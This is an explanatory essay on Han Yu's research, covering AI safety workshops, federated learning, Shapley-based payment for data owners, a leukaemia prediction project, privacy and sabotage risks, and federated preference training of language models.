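Neither method was ready for use outside toy worlds. Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be a harmful baseline. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, which would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling it. Relative reachability also requires a calculation for every pair of states, which means a million calculations for a world with only 1,000 states. The goal-based method has lasted better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single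 learned auxiliary goal to extend it to larger simulated worlds, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on it.

### After Macao

Yu's involvement with these workshops seems to have been brief. Six of the eight organisers went on to run AISafety 2020 with two new colleagues, but he wasn't among them. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) and *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) list the same six among the organisers of SafeAI 2020 and 2022, but not Yu. This needn't mean that he disagreed with them, since workshop organisers change often and his own research was moving elsewhere.

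He continued to do some work on ethics. In 2021 he organised a session on methods and applications of AI ethics at a conference on social computing, and on 30 March that year he gave an online talk for the Asian Productivity Organization (APO), an intergovernmental body based in Tokyo. According to APO's *Ethics of AI* (2021), the talk's subject was how to select recent advances in AI and build systems that meet ethical policy requirements. In 2024 he gave a public lecture on building ethics into technical AI frameworks. Judging by their titles and descriptions, these events were about applying ethics to current technology, which was also the priority in the survey.

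He helped to publicise the first international workshop on federated learning at the 2019 conference in Macao. Between 2020 and 2026 he helped to organise at least 21 more workshops, 20 on federated learning and one on robust, secure and efficient machine learning.

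## How does he try to make federated learning trustworthy?

While Yu was writing about ethical AI in 2018, his field was entering what he later called "some sort of crisis". He told AI Singapore that the techniques of the time needed direct access to raw data, but that privacy laws in Singapore and the European Union had stopped companies from freely using the data they had collected. Federated learning, which Google had proposed shortly before, was a way around this because the data stay with their owners.

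One round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the data owners.
2. Each owner trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each owner sends back the changed model, or only the changes.
4. The coordinator averages the results into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The usual averaging rule is:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the model from owner k, n_k is the number of records that owner holds, and n is the total. A model is a long list of numbers, and the rule applies to each of them. If a hospital with 300 patients returns a value of 2 and one with 100 patients returns 4, the new value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

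Averaging the owners' models works when the owners hold the same kind of information about different people. In the example Yu gives the public, a bank learns from a shopping platform and a ride-hailing company. These companies hold different kinds of information about the same customers, so their models have no matching numbers to average and they need another procedure.

*Federated Learning*, Yu's 2019 textbook with Qiang Yang, Yang Liu and three others, covers both situations and has a chapter on rewarding data owners. TrustFUL, the NTU laboratory he co-founded in 2021, had a grant from AI Singapore. It is led by Liu Yang, who is not the Yang Liu who co-wrote the book and later moved to Tsinghua University. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a set of Yu's slides from about 2022, adds two aims to his usual definition of trustworthy AI: models that each owner can adapt, and knowledge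 that carries over between sectors.

### Paying for data that nobody can see

Normally every data owner receives the same model, however little it contributed. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) warn that owners with good data may see the others as free riders and stop taking part. They distinguish seven meanings of fairness. Some are meant to protect the people who will use the model, for example by reducing differences in how it treats different groups. Yu's papers mostly concern contribution fairness, which means rewarding each owner according to what it contributed. This covers only the data owners, such as hospitals and companies, whereas Fairness in Design considers everyone a product affects.

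Payment can also come late, because a federation may have no money until its model earns some. In 2020 Yu and colleagues proposed a scheme that tracks each owner's "regret", the gap between what it should have received and what it has received, and accounts for how long it has waited. The scheme tries to keep regret similar across owners and steady over time, but it must first have a measure of each owner's contribution.

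The easiest way to measure each owner's contribution is to ask how much data they have and how good it is, but this only works if they are honest. Another way is to reward owners whose updates resemble the combined model. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can undervalue an owner whose data complement everyone else's. For example, a hospital with unusual patients could be undervalued even though its data may improve the model most.

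Liu, Chen and colleagues, including Yu, instead use the Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the group could form:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out owner i. V(S) is the performance of a model trained on that coalition's data, and n is now the number of owners. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The version printed in *GTG-Shapley* lacks a division by n, though the worked example there is correct.)

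Suppose three hospitals could improve a model's accuracy over some baseline by these amounts:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 22 | 22 | 31 |

There are six orders in which they could join:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 20 | 1 |
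| B, C, A | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Average | 14.17 | 14.17 | 2.67 |

The shares add up to 31 points, the full gain, but simpler rules give different totals. Crediting each hospital with what it could achieve alone would give 45 points, because it ignores the overlap between A and B. Crediting each with what the group would lose if it left would give only 19. With a budget of $310,000, the Shapley shares give A and B about $141,700 each and C about $26,700.

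The catch is that every entry in the first table needs its own trained model. Three hospitals form seven non-empty coalitions, but eight form 255. GTG-Shapley gets round this in three ways:

- **Rebuilding:** the coordinator stores each owner's update from the round. To estimate a coalition's model, it adds only the members' updates, weighted by data size, to the model that began the round. Nobody has to train again.
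- **Skipping tests:** in a trial with rebuilt models, testing them took about 98.5% of the computing time. So if a round barely improved the shared model, everyone scores zero for it. If the first few owners in an order already account for nearly all of a round's gain, the rest score zero in that order.
- **Rotating the front places:** whoever comes first in an order tends to look the most valuable. The owners therefore take turns at the front, and only the remaining places are random.

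These shortcuts make the shares less accurate, and small contributors lose the most. Suppose the coordinator in the example above ignored any remaining gain below 2 points. C would lose its single point in the two orders where it comes last, so its share would drop from 2.67 to 2.33, while A and B would lose nothing. The rebuilt models also differ somewhat from what each coalition would have produced by itself, because after the first round the starting model already contains everybody's earlier work.

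Liu and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which they divided among ten simulated owners in five ways. When all the owners had similar data, it was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. Its estimates came within 0.01 of the exact Shapley values in all five settings except the one where each owner held mostly two of the ten digits. It still outperformed the other methods there, but that setting most resembles a group of hospitals with different patients.

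### The leukaemia project

The main practical test came from Yidu Cloud, a Beijing company that sells AI services for healthcare. One of its clients, a drug company, wanted to predict whether acute leukaemia would return after a stem-cell transplant. Eight hospitals had relevant data, but their staff had no training in machine learning and the quality of their labels varied. The client wanted to pay more for better data without looking at any of it.

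To make federated learning more trustworthy, Yu's team designed Contribution-Aware Federated Learning, which measures how much each hospital contributes to a shared model. An evaluation server specifies a combination of hospitals, the main server combines their encrypted updates, and the evaluation server receives the resulting model's loss and accuracy. It uses many such results to calculate each hospital's contribution and identify the best-performing subset, so the coordinator can leave weak contributors out of the shared model. The client receives a report of the contributions, which it can use to divide its budget and answer complaints from hospitals.

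*Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that its framework evaluated contributions 2.84 times faster than the best existing approach, and that the models it trained were on average 2.62% more accurate than the previous system's. AI Singapore gives both figures in its account of the leukaemia project, but its wording suggests that the contribution scores became more accurate. The figures describe the framework in general, and leukaemia was only one of its uses. *CAreFL*, a set of slides by the paper's first author, Zelei Liu, lists a leukaemia project with 62,000 patients alongside others on biopsies and pneumonia.

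Yidu Cloud had the framework in service from March 2021, which is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a simulation. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret, because a comparison with a previous system reflects every difference between the two. The fairness of the payments depends on the test data. If few of the test patients resemble those at one hospital, that hospital will seem to contribute little. It would then lose income, and the coordinator might drop it from the model, which would make the model worse for its patients.

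### Leaks and sabotage

Storing data locally doesn't by itself keep them private. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), a survey Yu wrote with Lingjuan Lyu and five others, covers attacks on privacy and robustness, and the defences against them.

A model update can reveal the data used to produce it. Suppose a hospital trains a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, on a single patient aged 60 with a blood reading of 8. If one step of training changes the constant by 0.01, it changes the weight for age by 60 times as much, 0.6, and the weight for the blood reading by 8 times as much, 0.08. Anyone who sees the update can divide each weight's change by the constant's change and recover both values exactly. Larger batches and more complex models make this harder, but attackers have other methods, such as testing whether a particular person's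 record was in the training data.

One defence is to add random noise to the updates, which makes the model less accurate. Another is encryption that lets the coordinator combine updates without reading them. This takes more computing and stops the coordinator from checking whether an individual update looks suspicious. It is also hard to combine with Shapley payments, which depend on how well each hospital does alone, so someone has to test a model built only from that hospital's update. Unless the test also runs under encryption, whoever does it can see the update that the encryption was meant to hide.

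Plain averaging is easy to sabotage. Suppose ten owners with equal amounts of data are adjusting one number. Nine send a change of +1 and the tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so one owner has reversed the work of the other nine. Taking the median would give +1 and defeat the attack. However, it would also mean ignoring an honest owner whose patients really are different, the same owner a fair payment scheme should protect. The median is not a complete defence either, since the survey cites a 2020 attack aimed at aggregation rules meant to withstand sabotage.

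Yu describes federated learning more simply to wider audiences. He sums it up on one slide with "Privacy is preserved", and he told AI Singapore in an interview that a bank could learn from other companies "without exposing any private information". Taken literally, these claims are too strong. But in the same interview he called this "only a very high-level vision" and said that making the process secure and robust would take a lot of work.

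Yu also counts the ability to handle large models as part of robustness. With the Chinese energy company ENN, his team trained a fault-detection model with 29 million parameters and sent only its more important blocks over the network. Traffic fell from 368 GB to 104 GB and retraining time from 52 hours to 14.5, with no loss of performance. At the available 2 MB per second, sending 368 GB takes about 51 hours, so almost all of the time saved came from sending less data.

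### One model or many

Averaging can also fail when everyone is honest. If a treatment helps at one hospital and harms at another, the two models may have values of +1 and −1, and the average, 0, is wrong for both. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), by Alysa Ziying Tan, Yu, Lizhen Cui and Qiang Yang, sorts the remedies by whether they work on the data, the model, its architecture, or the similarity between owners. A coordinator can make the owners' data more alike, train a shared model that adapts easily, let each owner keep part of its model private, or have owners learn mainly from others like themselves. Personalisation also reduces the conflict over unusual hospitals, because a hospital that gains little from the average can still benefit from the parts it shares.

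### Language models and agents

Yu told AI Singapore that he wanted to combine federated learning with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He is one of six co-authors of *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for doing so. The method is designed for organisations that want to train a language model on their users' preferences without pooling the preference data.

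It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, marks the better one, and trains the model to widen this margin:

margin = log(p_better / p_better,0) − log(p_worse / p_worse,0)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the 0 marks the probability under a frozen reference copy. If training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, the margin is log 4, about 1.39.

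Zhu and colleagues split the model into shared and private parts. The large pretrained core stays frozen. Next to it sits a small adapter, which the owners train and the coordinator averages. For a 768-by-768 block of the model, their adapter has 12,288 numbers to send instead of 589,824. Each owner keeps three things to itself: the final layer that chooses words, a layer that balances shared and local information, and a scorer that rates answers directly. The scorer's verdict goes into the margin:

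combined margin = DPO margin + weight × scale × (score of better answer − score of worse answer)

The scale keeps the two signals at a similar size, and the weight rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. In each round, an owner first trains its private components with the adapter frozen, then trains the adapter with those components frozen, and uploads only the adapter.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the trained model gave the better answer a higher probability, where guessing would score 50%:

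| Test | Plain averaging with DPO | Best rival | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10 owners | 76.45% | 80.43% | 85.23% |
| Code security, 11 owners | 84.09% | 88.25% | 92.80% |
| Three owners with different subjects | 68.30% | 70.61% | 73.44% |

The private scorer seems to matter, since the film-review result fell to 81.94% without it. But the experiments were small: the main model was DistilGPT2, the larger one had only 1.1 billion parameters, and all the owners were simulated on one graphics card. FedPDPO reached just 58.92% on questions answered from the web, which were part of the third test. The results also measure how a model ranks two existing answers, not what it would write.

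Researchers haven't settled which parts of a model to share and which to keep private. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, do the opposite of Zhu and colleagues by having owners share the base model and keep the adapters private. Under either approach, a personalised model learns whatever its owner prefers. If a clinic's staff prefer confident answers to correct ones, its model will learn to give confident answers, and the coordinator can't inspect the preferences to find out.

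Yu also appears to be one of 29 co-authors on *Foundation Protocol* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a design for AI agents that trade and work together. The paper lists a Han Yu alongside Qiang Yang, Yu's long-standing collaborator, and includes NTU among the institutions. It proposes common rules by which agents, people and organisations can identify one another, set budgets, issue signed receipts and leave records for an auditor. It leaves the choice of reputation system, the subject of Yu's early work, to adopters. The main text describes an architecture and an imagined company, with no measured results.

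### An exchange for data

Yu says his ultimate goal is a "trustable and auditable data trading exchange platform", like a stock exchange for data. Data owners would be paid for helping to build other people's models, without handing over their data. His group has already built a demonstration of a federated network that runs on auctions.

An open exchange would attract people who want to be paid without doing the work. Researchers at Wilfrid Laurier University found that a participant can sometimes submit a disguised update that adds nothing but passes basic checks and earns a contribution score of about 15 to 20% under common methods. This may go unnoticed because the model doesn't necessarily get worse.

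A participant could also exploit Shapley payments more simply, by registering twice with the same data. Suppose hospital A in the earlier example did this and the copy added nothing to accuracy. Its two accounts together would earn 16 points instead of 14.17, with the extra points coming from B and C. Eight known hospitals under contract are unlikely to try this, but an exchange with thousands of traders would have to check identities and look for copies in data it isn't allowed to see.

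Shi and colleagues note that federated learning research often assumes that data owners are honest, the coordinator is trustworthy, and the market has only one federation. Rival firms have a further reason to stay out, because a better shared model may help a competitor more than it helps them. In 2022, Xiaohu Wu and Yu worked out when a market can stay stable if competing firms train together.

Pricing would be difficult even if everyone were honest. The value of data depends on what the buyer already has, whereas a share in a company is worth much the same to any buyer. Hospital C's data are worth 5 points to a buyer who has no data and 1 point to a buyer who already has A's and B's. A signed receipt can prove that C delivered an update, but to prove what the update was worth, C and the buyer must agree on a test, and somebody must be willing to show the data it uses.
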